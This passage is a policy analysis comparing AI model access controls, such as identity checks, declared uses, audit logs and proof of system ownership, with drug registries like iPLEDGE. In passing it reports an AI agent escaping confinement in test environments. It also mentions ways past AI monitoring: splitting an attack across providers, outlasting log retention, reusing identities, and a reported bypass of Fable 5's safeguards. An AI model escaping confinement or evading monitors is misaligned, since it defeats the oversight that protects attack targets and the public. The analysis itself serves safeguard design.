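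A member who turns off the stricter setting, or no longer has a qualifying key registered, can lose approval and must repeat the identity check to seek it again. Like iPLEDGE's monthly pregnancy test, this is a condition that members must keep meeting, but it concerns the security of the account, while the pregnancy test concerns the harm itself. In May, OpenAI wrote that broader access would require more confidence in who was using a model, what systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised. An identity check covers only the first of these. Providers can search for the targets and the work in audit logs, which are a separate mechanism.

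Anthropic's procedure is similar and also runs through Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants may have to take a live selfie, and the company uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. That limit protects customers' privacy, but it also means the records, unlike a drug registry's, aren't meant for studying what happened after access began.

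### Screening for people who hide their purpose

Patients usually want to avoid the harm a drug registry is meant to prevent, so the programme can believe most of what they report. A patient may answer some questions untruthfully to avoid a delay, but seldom joins to cause that harm.

An AI developer must identify applicants who intend to misuse its model. A genuine passport doesn't show what its holder intends, so an attacker with no record can pass an identity check without lying. One with a bad record can borrow a friend's identity or set up a company. The developer therefore has to use other evidence as well, such as work history, risk screening and signals from the device, to predict who will misuse the model. Because very few applicants are malicious, most of the errors will be honest people wrongly flagged as risks, even if the predictions are accurate overall.

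In an invented example, 1,000,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 90 percent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the others.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Admitted | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| All applicants | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The check kept out nine-tenths of the malicious users, which may make it well worthwhile. But fewer than one in a hundred of the people it rejected were malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence against anyone. The ten malicious users who got in now have verified accounts, and the check gives no way to tell them from the other 989,901 users.

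A more precise check would greatly help honest applicants. If the rate of wrongful rejection fell to 0.1 percent, the check would turn down about 1,000 honest people, and roughly one rejection in twelve would be correct. But it would still admit ten malicious people. If the danger comes from a single capable attacker, that may be too many, and the developer will need other safeguards however well the check performs on average.

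The calculation also assumes that each person applies once. If a malicious applicant can return with a new identity, and each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. This figure is probably too high because real attempts aren't independent, and whatever exposed the applicant the first time may do so again. Still, a limit of one verification per ID matters because it makes repeat attempts harder, though applicants can get around it with stolen identities.

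Pregnancy tests also produce false positives, but a doctor can order another test that directly checks for pregnancy. A developer has no comparable test for intent, though it can offer another review. Anthropic allows several attempts, invites people who still can't verify to contact it, and can look at the records Persona holds when it considers an appeal. OpenAI may offer another attempt or an appeal, but its support staff can't override a result or explain the checks behind it. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a better application, but at the error rates in the example, it also leaves 111 honest people without an explanation for every malicious one. Neither company gives its real error rates on its verification pages.

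A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, describes one such rejection. The writer had held trusted access since April 2026 through a work account that couldn't use the stricter sign-in setting. The writer says they opened a personal account on the advice of support staff and passed the Persona check, but were then told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible. Nobody has confirmed the story. The rule against verifying twice, a safeguard against people with many accounts, may have caused the rejection, even though the writer had opened the second account to comply with the sign-in requirement.

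### What the isotretinoin registry achieved

iPLEDGE replaced a system that relied on the doctor's word. Under the earlier programme, called SMART and introduced in 2002, a doctor put a yellow sticker on the prescription to confirm that the patient had met the requirements, including negative pregnancy tests. The pharmacist looked for the sticker but had no central record to compare it with. From March 2006, the pharmacist instead had to obtain an authorization from a database that held the test result. The change amounts to a large trial of something AI developers are also considering, which is whether to replace a customer's statement with a verified record.

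The measured improvement was small. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of the iPLEDGE Program on Isotretinoin Fetal Exposure in an Integrated Health Care System*, compared women treated before and after the change. They found 3.11 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses of treatment under the old sticker programme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study covered one health system and only about thirty exposures, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit over the sticker programme, but it does make a dramatic one unlikely. The benefit might be much larger compared with no programme at all.

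National reports are harder to interpret. *US Food and Drug Administration Reports of Pregnancy and Pregnancy-Related Adverse Events Associated With Isotretinoin* (Tkachenko, Singer and colleagues, 2019) counted 6,740 pregnancies reported to FDA between 1997 and 2017. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE became compulsory, and stayed between 218 and 310 a year from 2011. The later fall may not mean that the pregnancy rate fell, because there is no reliable figure for how many women were taking the drug. A programme that requires doctors to report pregnancies will uncover cases that nobody would have reported before, which may account for part of the peak. Similarly, an AI developer that started to look properly for misuse would publish worse figures in the first year.

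The effect may be modest partly because the registry can verify a pregnancy test but not whether the patient becomes pregnant in the following month. A negative result shows that she probably wasn't pregnant on the day of the test. Testing keeps the drug from patients who are already pregnant and limits how long an exposure can last, but preventing pregnancy during treatment depends on contraception, which pharmacists can't observe. Identity checks can leave a longer gap, since a developer may verify a customer once and then rely on that result for a year. A developer that hosts its model can monitor the customer's use between checks, but it needs other tools to do so.

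The registry's worst failure was technical and began on 13 December 2021, when the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new platform run by a different contractor. Doctors, pharmacists and patients were locked out of their accounts, and callers to the help line waited for hours or never got through. A patient who can become pregnant had seven days after her test to collect the capsules, so a login problem could let a valid test result expire. The failure also delayed prescriptions for men, whose treatment carries no risk of pregnancy, because every prescription needed authorization from the same system. FDA didn't operate the platform, so it had to press the manufacturers to repair it, and problems continued into January.

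OpenAI has had a smaller failure of this kind. It says in its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak that it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to apply again under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access. It didn't explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected.

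The sign-in rules can also lock out an honest user. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the stricter setting turns off passwords and recovery by email or text message. A user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account for good, and support staff can't restore it. Even with a valid recovery key, the user must wait 48 hours. That could be a long wait for a security researcher responding to a break-in, although a colleague with access could take over.

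These users still have alternatives that isotretinoin patients lacked in 2021, because they keep ordinary ChatGPT and can apply to Anthropic. Every isotretinoin manufacturer depended on the same registry, so patients could not avoid the checks by switching manufacturers, but one bad software release stopped the whole supply.

### Could AI providers share records?

If one AI developer removes a customer who then applies to another, the second developer may not know why the first removed them. An attacker can also split a task between two companies so that each sees only a harmless-looking half. Pharmacies faced a similar problem with opioids when some patients got prescriptions from several doctors and filled each one at a different pharmacy.

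American states responded with prescription-monitoring databases, which every state now has. Pharmacies report each controlled drug they dispense, with the names of the patient and the prescriber. A doctor or pharmacist can look up the patient's history, including drugs from other pharmacies, before deciding whether to supply more. Many states exchange records with one another. Unlike iPLEDGE, these databases generally don't block a supply automatically.

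In *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, Buchmueller and Carey (2018) found that measures of misuse, including the share of patients who obtained opioids from many doctors or pharmacies, fell in states that required doctors to consult the prescription database. They found no effect in states where consultation was voluntary. The benefit was also greater when the duty applied broadly than when it applied only if the doctor was already suspicious. For AI, this suggests that a voluntary list of banned customers would achieve little if a developer consulted it only when an application already looked wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the opioid databases track people who mostly use their own names, whereas a malicious AI customer has a strong reason not to.

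Patient registries can seriously harm privacy. In 2009 an intruder claimed to have copied more than eight million patients' records from Virginia's database and demanded $10 million for them. Police access has also caused disputes. Oregon's law required investigators to get a court order before seeing a patient's records, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that the Drug Enforcement Administration could obtain them with its own subpoena. Patients who had gone to a pharmacy for treatment had little say in who later read their records.

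AI records could reveal even more. A security team's requests may identify its clients, the flaws in their networks and the defences they haven't yet built, so a shared database of requests would be a valuable target for the attackers it was meant to stop. Developers could limit the damage by sharing much less, perhaps only a notice that one of them had removed a named customer for confirmed misuse. Even that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that verification data stays between the user, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires disclosure. Persona works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so matching identities may soon be technically possible, but sharing a contractor doesn't give either company permission to see the other's records.

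The kind of information developers share matters more than the amount. If everyone rejected by the earlier illustrative check applied to a second developer, whose check was equally accurate but made unrelated mistakes, the second developer would admit 9 of the 90 malicious applicants and about 9,900 of the 9,999 honest ones. If the two companies honoured each other's rejections, they would keep all of these people out, or about 1,100 honest applicants for each attacker. Sharing failed checks would therefore spread each company's errors across the market. Opioid databases avoid this particular problem because they record the drugs supplied rather than other people's suspicions. The closest AI equivalent would be a record of the approvals customers hold and of investigated misuse, which customers could contest.

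Competition law is another obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same security firms, and an agreement between rivals to refuse the same customers can look like a boycott. A shared list would also reveal each company's customers to the other, and a small developer might depend on its larger rivals for entries. With opioids, the state runs the database and the law requires pharmacies to report to it, so no pharmacy chain decides who appears in it. Banking has a looser arrangement. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects institutions from liability when they voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. AI developers would probably need a similar statute, or a public body to hold the records, before they could confidently share much.

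### Checks by the sellers of computing power

An attacker who runs a model from published weights never has to apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for access, but still needs computers, and training a leading model takes a great many. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) therefore proposes identity checks at the cloud companies that rent out advanced chips. These companies would verify customers who use more than a threshold amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk cases. The government would update the threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim considered the scheme more precise than restricting chip exports, because a cloud company can cut off one customer while still serving the rest. Most customers would also avoid the check, since very few need enough computing power to train a frontier model.

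In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a broader version, which would require American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented computing, storage and networks) to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the duty would extend to the providers' foreign resellers, and likened the required Customer Identification Programs to KYC rules in other industries. The identity requirement would implement Executive Order 13984, which concerned malicious hacking in general. Another part of the proposal covered the training of large AI models that could assist such hacking.

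The think tank ITIF supported the aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective. One difficulty comes from the rule's scope. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for information, and a foreign attacker has a strong incentive to rent through an American company.

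The rule seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as proposed in a summary based on a March 2025 copy. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which the AI-training part relied on, but the older order behind the identity checks remained.

Congress has since taken up a related gap. BIS doesn't treat the provision of cloud computing as an export, so a foreign customer may be able to rent a chip that it couldn't legally buy. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for a bill to let BIS license and penalise remote access to controlled technology (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). A licensing rule would give providers a strong reason to find out who their customers are, even if it didn't prescribe a method. *Toward a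 Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes combining KYC for buyers of computing power with a global registry of chips and checks on where the chips are after sale. The proposal is meant to make it possible to halt dangerous training runs altogether, which requires tracing the hardware as well as the customer.

A cloud company is in roughly the same position as a drug wholesaler. It can see who is buying and how much, so it can spot very large orders. But it usually knows less than the model's developer about what the customer is doing, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. An order-size threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would therefore miss someone who downloads a capable model and runs it on a few rented chips to attack a hospital.

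## Declared uses and audit logs when a model has no fixed purpose

A developer can verify a customer's name without knowing what the customer wants the model for. Drug regulation starts with the intended use. FDA approves a drug for an indication, which names a disease and often a kind of patient, and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for that use. That judgment can change completely with the use. Thalidomide's makers first sold it as a sedative, and no sedative is worth a risk of severe birth defects. FDA accepts the same risk, under restrictions, when the drug is used to treat multiple myeloma, a deadly cancer.

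Once FDA has settled on a use and its risks, it can choose conditions to fit them. A programme with safe-use elements must have at least one goal that addresses a specific serious risk on the drug's label, as FDA explains in its guidance on programme design. For isotretinoin that risk is birth defects, so the condition is a negative pregnancy test, which checks whether the patient is pregnant regardless of what she says about her plans.

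The pregnancy test required for isotretinoin applies even to uses that FDA never reviewed. The drug's approved indication is severe acne that hasn't responded to other treatments. A dermatologist who prescribes it for milder acne is going off-label, but a patient who can become pregnant still needs the test before the pharmacist can dispense the drug.

A general-purpose model has no list of indications. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it contrasted the product with AI systems designed for one use and invited customers to try it on virtually any task in English. Carpenter and Ezell see a related difficulty for approval regulation in defining the product a regulator would approve. Since developers can't weigh benefit and risk for every possible use, they have asked customers to declare a specific use.

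### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through a private beta. On the sign-up form, applicants gave their intended use or, if they weren't sure, described their current product, according to *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days*, an account by the start-up Flowrite. OpenAI did a stricter check before a product went live, asking whether the use was one it supported, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would handle misuse, and who the end users were. Any application that served more than five people counted as live, even inside one company, and Packt's *Going live* warned developers that they could lose access immediately if they launched without approval.

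This review gave each product something close to an indication. OpenAI favoured narrow products, because one that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to misuse. Developers could make a product safer by keeping a person in the loop, restricting who could use it, filtering its output or holding it to one topic. A reviewer can understand and test the purpose of a tool that only summarises letters, for example. But the reviewer still relied partly on the applicant's word. On one form, OpenAI asked developers for a rough video of the product and their own confirmation that it complied with policy.

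The rules became more detailed as applications came in. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that OpenAI clarified its ban on generators of tweets and Instagram posts in February 2021 and added detailed case-by-case requirements in March. By November it had lists of uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed. That month OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list so developers could start experimenting at once, but it kept the review before launch.

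OpenAI dropped the review a year later. According to its notice, developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application from October 2022, and no longer had to register one from November. A user quoted the notice in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI expected a mix of automated and manual monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively, with less friction for developers. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, it also attributed the change to better automated monitoring. In a TechCrunch report carried by The Verge, a spokesperson gave the further reason that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process".

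A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the review was ineffective, because developers who had read the rules may have dropped forbidden ideas before applying. OpenAI also didn't report in its announcements how many forbidden uses the reviewers caught.

OpenAI's experience of actual misuse is a better argument. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than the disinformation it had prepared for. These included spam for dubious medical products and roleplay of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of generated text because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles, but a pilot study then suggested that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Reviewers working from a list of dangerous uses can only look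 for uses that someone has already thought of.

### Microsoft's list of permitted uses

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, kept a list of permitted uses for longer. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to attest to every use they planned and limited them to the uses they had selected on a form. *Azure OpenAI Serviceの利用申請*, a Japanese blog post (hepokon365, 2024), reproduced the options. One option covered generating business content such as proposals and reports, and a separate one covered journalism. Another let customers generate data to fine-tune another Azure model, but only their own staff could do so.

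Such a list will leave out harmless uses that nobody anticipated. In *Use cases for OpenAI model access*, Tompkins (2023) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to apply on behalf of a family-friendly game. No approved use seemed to cover the game completely, and the sign-up form had no working link for suggesting a new one. According to Microsoft's *Data and Privacy*, the company at first made existing customers reapply to add a use, and later let them attest to it instead. This saved honest customers time, but it also made it easier to declare a use inaccurately.

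Microsoft has since dropped the list for most Azure customers, who can now use most models for anything consistent with its product terms and code of conduct. They still have to register for certain restricted models, or for permission to turn off content filters or abuse monitoring. Microsoft's 2025 form *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* still permitted only listed uses.

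Both companies used to specify permitted uses and now specify prohibited ones. Customers now declare a use mainly when they want an exception. Under the policies that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI may let a partner do something its rules otherwise forbid, after it reviews the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The permission covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. It is closer to a drug's indication than anything in the ordinary rules, but OpenAI grants it case by case, and it would be hard to extend to millions of users.

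The biology programmes apply declared uses to a wider group. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected organisations that work to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and maintain strong security. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the first. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models for biology must apply through a separate tier and describe their proposed uses, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

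"Life sciences research" is a very broad indication. A laboratory designing a vaccine and one making a virus more transmissible could both claim it truthfully. OpenAI therefore considers more than the purpose before it relaxes safeguards under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, including the institution's biosafety and security controls. Toh and Jain are even warier of declared purposes, since under their rule a modest purpose can't lower a powerful model's tier.

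### One demonstration and one live target

In May 2026, OpenAI illustrated its cyber levels with two requests that show why a use attestation is hard to compare with actual use. A user asks for a working demonstration of a known flaw, then asks to try it on a live system. OpenAI's commentary describes the demonstration as a way to confirm a repair in an authorised environment, but the user's request mentions neither.

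The request aimed at the live system includes an address but doesn't show who owns the system. A security team testing its own website could send the same words as an intruder. The customer's attestation would not distinguish them, because the intruder would also claim to have permission.

None of the published replies includes a check of who owns the target system. At the middle level of access, the model declined the live test even though the requester could have owned the system, while at the most permissive level it prepared the attack. The replies differed because OpenAI trusted one account more than the other, although the evidence about the target was the same for both.

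Whether a system's owner has agreed to a security test can be checked outside the conversation. If somebody does check, permission is more like a pregnancy test than a statement of good intentions. OpenAI requires ownership or permission in its vetted cyber programme, and may ask applicants for "verification or trust information". That could include proof of control over a target, but OpenAI's overview doesn't mention such proof.

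### Evidence that is harder to fake

The table ranks four kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake. The ranking is an inference from what a dishonest applicant would have to do to fake each one.

| Evidence | What a dishonest applicant must do | What genuine evidence still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | Click it | Whether any of the statement is true |
| Signed contract | Accept liability, or sign through a company with nothing to lose | Whether the customer keeps the promise |
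| Proof of control over a system | Break into the system first, or deceive the people who run it | What the customer does with the output elsewhere |
| Approval by an institutional safety committee | Deceive the committee, or invent an institution that can withstand a phone call | Whether each request belongs to the approved project |

A tick-box still has some value because it shows honest customers where the limits are and gives the developer a clear reason to close the account of anyone who later breaches them. A contract adds the threat of a lawsuit, which matters much more to a bank or an established security firm than to a criminal in another country using someone else's name.

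Certificate authorities already require proof of control before they vouch for a website. They ask the applicant to place a random code on the site or in the domain's records, which normally only someone in control can do. An AI developer could require a similar code before a live security test. A code on the server itself would be better evidence than one in the domain's records, since anyone who registers a domain can point it at a stranger's server. If an outside firm is doing the test, its client would have to place the code, so the firm could not begin the test on its own.

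Some systems, such as the controllers in a factory, have nowhere convenient to display a code. For these, the developer could ask for a signed authorisation from the owner and confirm it using contact details found independently. This takes longer and is easier to get wrong, but it still gives the developer evidence beyond the applicant's word.

Biology has no equivalent of a server that can display a code, so institutional approval is more useful there. The panel described in Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024* (2024) reviews all university projects at Stanford facilities that involve biosafety activities. It also covers a neighbouring veterans' health system under an agreement. A developer could ask a Stanford biologist to show the panel's approval of a project, then confirm it with the panel. The panel's members would know more about the laboratory than any developer would, and they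 wouldn't be approving their own request.

However, a biosafety committee judges whether people can do laboratory work safely. It might never review a project carried out entirely on a computer, even if the resulting design were dangerous. Researchers without an institution would need to pay an outside committee or go without access. Committee approval can also be months old and cover a whole project, while proof of control can concern one system on the day of the test. Proof of control is therefore the better evidence for a live security test, even though committee approval may be harder to fake.

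### What logs add and what they miss

All of this evidence comes before the customer uses the model. An audit log records what the customer then does, which is why monitoring could replace much of OpenAI's early review. OpenAI announced the end of that review and a default 30-day retention period for customers' data in the same list of changes.

Some misuse is visible only when a reviewer can see several requests together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may indicate an attack. A log also lets the developer cut off the account and look for others behaving the same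 way. Drug registries help FDA learn about a drug's risks, and logs similarly help developers learn about misuse that application forms would not reveal, such as the medical spam OpenAI discovered.

Audit logs conflict with the zero-retention agreements that many business customers have paid for. Under these agreements, the provider keeps neither the customer's requests nor the model's replies after processing them. A hospital may want this to protect patients' records, and a security firm may want it to keep its clients' unfixed security flaws secret.

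When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention for all traffic, even where customers had zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic keeps the data because some misuse can be detected only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models*. Automated systems review the stored data by default, and Anthropic then deletes it unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it.

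Anthropic had predicted that customers would dislike the retention rule, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that they pushed back. The company then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring with the option to store the data in a cloud account the customer controls. While it introduces the system, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. The offer excludes Mythos, and Anthropic's real-time filters still apply to everyone.

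OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described a different compromise in August. Under its Private Safety Processing, automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, but OpenAI's staff can't read the requests. The data stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer can look at the full record and decide whether to share it. OpenAI was then testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

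This protects confidential work well, but it makes a disputed warning hard to resolve. An honest security firm can show OpenAI the requests and explain them. A malicious customer will refuse, and so may an honest one whose clients have forbidden disclosure. OpenAI would then have to act on the warning without seeing the requests that triggered it, or leave a possible attacker with access. For the models with the fewest safeguards, it seems reasonable to require that a human can inspect flagged requests. OpenAI doesn't include zero retention in its vetted cyber programme by default, though customers can discuss it separately.

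Declared uses can also weaken the logs. Microsoft let customers apply to opt out of both data logging and human review if they had a low-risk use and met other eligibility criteria, according to *How can I opt out of human review for my data*, a reply on its support site. But a customer who planned to misuse the model would have had a strong incentive to declare a low-risk use.

Even a complete log covers only what happens on the provider's own computers. A patient attacker can spread a project over more than 30 days, and automated review may come too late if an agent finishes an attack in an hour. A log entry is no better than the original request as evidence of who owns a target, unless the developer recorded the authorised targets beforehand. If it did, software could compare the addresses in the log with those on the permission. A specific declaration is much more useful for this than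 a category such as "security testing".

### Off-label prescribing and undeclared use

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for uses the FDA hasn't approved. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that about a fifth of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label. The practice is lawful because the FDA restricts what manufacturers may promote but generally leaves the treatment of individual patients to doctors. It helps children and people with rare diseases, for whom companies often haven't run trials, but the same study found little or no scientific support for nearly three-quarters of off-label use.

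AI customers formally have less freedom than doctors. A doctor can prescribe an epilepsy drug for nerve pain without asking the FDA, but an Azure customer in 2024 had to file a form before using a model for anything the customer hadn't already listed. Going beyond a declared use usually breaks the customer's agreement, even if the new use is harmless. Whether it is also illegal depends on what the customer does.

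A developer may never notice that a customer has departed from the declared use, just as a pharmacist often can't see the diagnosis behind a prescription. Off-label prescribing is tolerable because a licensed doctor has examined the patient, keeps a medical record and can face a malpractice claim. When an AI customer changes purpose, there is usually no comparable professional responsible for the decision. Professional discretion can also fail, as it did when doctors prescribed restricted fentanyl products meant for cancer pain to patients without cancer.

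A better rule for AI would follow the isotretinoin example and treat purpose and safety conditions differently. A qualified security tester could change methods or look for a different kind of flaw without a new application, perhaps with a note in the log. Testing a different live system would require new proof of the owner's permission every time. This rule would allow harmless changes of purpose, which developers are poor at predicting, and focus checks on permission, which is closely tied to the harm. It would work less well in biology, where no single fact is as closely tied to the harm as ownership is in security testing.

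### Advice, instructions and actions

One objection to the comparison is that a drug is a substance while a model supplies information, and medicine treats the two differently. Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, by Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, points out that American doctors can face prosecution for prescribing Schedule I drugs, the most tightly controlled class, but no federal law forbids counseling patients about their use. Guidelines for addiction medicine recommend advising patients on safer use. Courts have also required doctors to warn patients about dangerous interactions with illicit drugs they already take.

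In *Conant v. Walters* (2002), a federal appeals court also protected doctors' freedom to discuss drugs they can't prescribe. It upheld an order that stopped officials from revoking a doctor's authority to prescribe controlled drugs merely for recommending marijuana. On this view, a model should likewise be free to explain how a cyberattack works to someone who has no right to carry one out.

That is a good argument against refusing whole subjects, but it doesn't cover everything a model can write. Etkin and Joralemon separate harm reduction from instruction. They want chatbots to explain how to test a drug for fentanyl, but treat directions for making methamphetamine as a liability. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a similar distinction in software, where Anthropic let Fable 5.1 find flaws but not write exploits for them. This distinction is harder to maintain in security than in medicine,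 because a defender may need a working exploit to confirm a repair. An exploit is also more than advice, because someone can run it directly.

Etkin and Joralemon also oppose tracking individual users, since people who fear surveillance may not ask for help, and they prefer aggregate signals of risk. This makes sense for someone worried about an overdose, but aggregate signals can't identify an account being used to assemble an attack. Both concerns are easier to address if the amount of logging depends on the tier, with light monitoring for public safety advice and full logs for customers who have asked for relaxed safeguards.

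Agents weaken the objection further because they can run programs, change files and connect to other computers themselves, so a user may not need to carry out the instructions. OpenAI's general rules have changed to reflect this. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure. The November 2026 version refers to high-stakes actions, including decisions, transactions and submissions. OpenAI also reworded its ban on giving tailored advice that requires a licence, which now applies to people who build or offer AI tools that advise others.

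An agent's actions may be easier to check than a model's text. To test a live system, an agent has to connect to it. If the agent runs on the provider's computers, the provider can compare each address the agent tries to reach with the systems the customer has proved it controls, and block any other connection. This would be close to the check a pharmacist makes before each supply. It would work only if the agent stayed confined, which OpenAI's test environments failed to ensure in the summer.

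## Who could act as the independent gatekeeper

Identity checks, proof of ownership and audit logs can each establish a fact, but someone must still decide whether a particular person should have a particular product. For prescription drugs, that gatekeeper is usually a doctor.

### Why courts rely on the prescriber

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a drug company can instead give an adequate warning to the prescriber, who decides what is right for the patient. The company doesn't know the patient, whereas the doctor's choice rests on "a knowledge of both patient and palliative", as a federal appeals court explained in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974).

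Wyeth nevertheless lost that case. An eight-month-old girl in Texas developed polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her the company's oral vaccine. No doctor had considered her case, and Wyeth had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine this way, so the court held that the company had to make sure a warning reached her parents. New Jersey's highest court later made another exception, for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients.

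Courts could reason similarly about AI. If a developer relied on a vetted security firm to screen users but knew that the firm forwarded every request without reading it, a court could find that the firm was not really acting as an intermediary.

Doctors suit the role for four reasons. First, they have examined the patient and can consult a medical record. Second, they are independent of the seller and usually earn the same whether or not the patient gets the drug. Medicare is an exception, because it pays doctors who give infusions in their own offices a percentage on top of the drug's price. Third, doctors owe the patient a duty of care, so a patient harmed by careless prescribing can sue the doctor personally. Fourth, they hold a licence that a state board can take away.

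The duty of care is the hardest of these to transfer to AI. A doctor owes it mainly to the patient, but someone who approves a cyberattacker's access usually has no relationship with the victim. Medicine has a partial precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. An AI gatekeeper's main obligation would need to be a similar duty to outsiders.

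### What drug regulators can take for granted

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval works partly because other institutions take over once a drug is on sale. The FDA decides whether a company may market the drug. Prescribers and, less visibly, the threat of lawsuits then control how people use it. Insurers add a further check because they generally pay only for listed drugs from recognised providers. In AI, the comparable professions and liability rules are still at an early stage.

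Carpenter and Ezell also note that the company that deploys a model may not have built it, and may lack the expertise and confidential information to test it properly. A deployer acting as a prescriber could therefore know its users well but understand the model poorly, whereas a doctor can at least read a label that summarises the manufacturer's trials.

Carpenter and Ezell warn against reading this as "an impossibility result". The conditions that support drug regulation may not yet exist for AI, but policy or changes in the industry could create them. Medical institutions developed alongside their regulators, and the FDA's testing standards improved as pharmacology and experimental methods advanced.

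The FDA can reject an unsafe drug without any doctor's help, but it can't run a programme like iPLEDGE without people who examine patients and refuse prescriptions. AI's lack of equivalent professions therefore matters even more for restricting access after approval than for approval itself.

### Seven candidates

The ratings below are judgements based on how each candidate works, because no published comparison of AI with drug regulation rates the candidates this way.

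| Candidate | Knowledge of the user | Independence from the seller | Personal duty of care | Licence to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Partial: application, identity check and logs | None | Weak: courts have hardly tested it | None |
| Customer's employer | Strong | Strong, but it wants the work done | Partial: it often pays for employees' wrongs at work | Rare outside regulated industries |
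| Cloud reseller | Weak: mostly billing and technical data | Weak: it earns money from use | Weak | None |
| University biosafety committee | Strong for laboratory projects | Strong | Weak: responsibility rests with the institution | Partial: the institution can lose research funding |
| Licensed security professional | Strong for the professional's own clients | Strong | Partial: contract and negligence law | Depends on the country |
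| Automated classifier | Sees requests but not the person | None: the seller usually builds it | None | None |
| Government | Partial: it may hold police or intelligence records | Partial | Weak: officials are hard to sue | None, though courts and voters can restrain it |

Developers have the best technical control, and the vetting rules described earlier show that they can gather substantial evidence. But a developer earns money when it approves a customer, and it also judges any complaint about its own refusal.

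An employer knows far more than the developer about the person using the model. It can check that a test belongs to a real project, and if an employee causes damage while doing the job, the victim can often sue the employer. This liability gives the employer a reason to be careful, although a firm with a deadline may also want its staff to have the strongest model available. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them.

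Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to businesses. They can cut off a customer, but they usually don't know what the customer is working on, and they make money when customers use the model more. They can still act against that interest, as Amazon did in June 2026, when its researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 even though Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud backer.

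Biosafety committees have a better claim to independence. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health require each committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. An institution that ignores the guidelines can lose federal research money, which is a serious threat to a university. Like Stanford's panel, though, these committees may never review a project done entirely on a computer.

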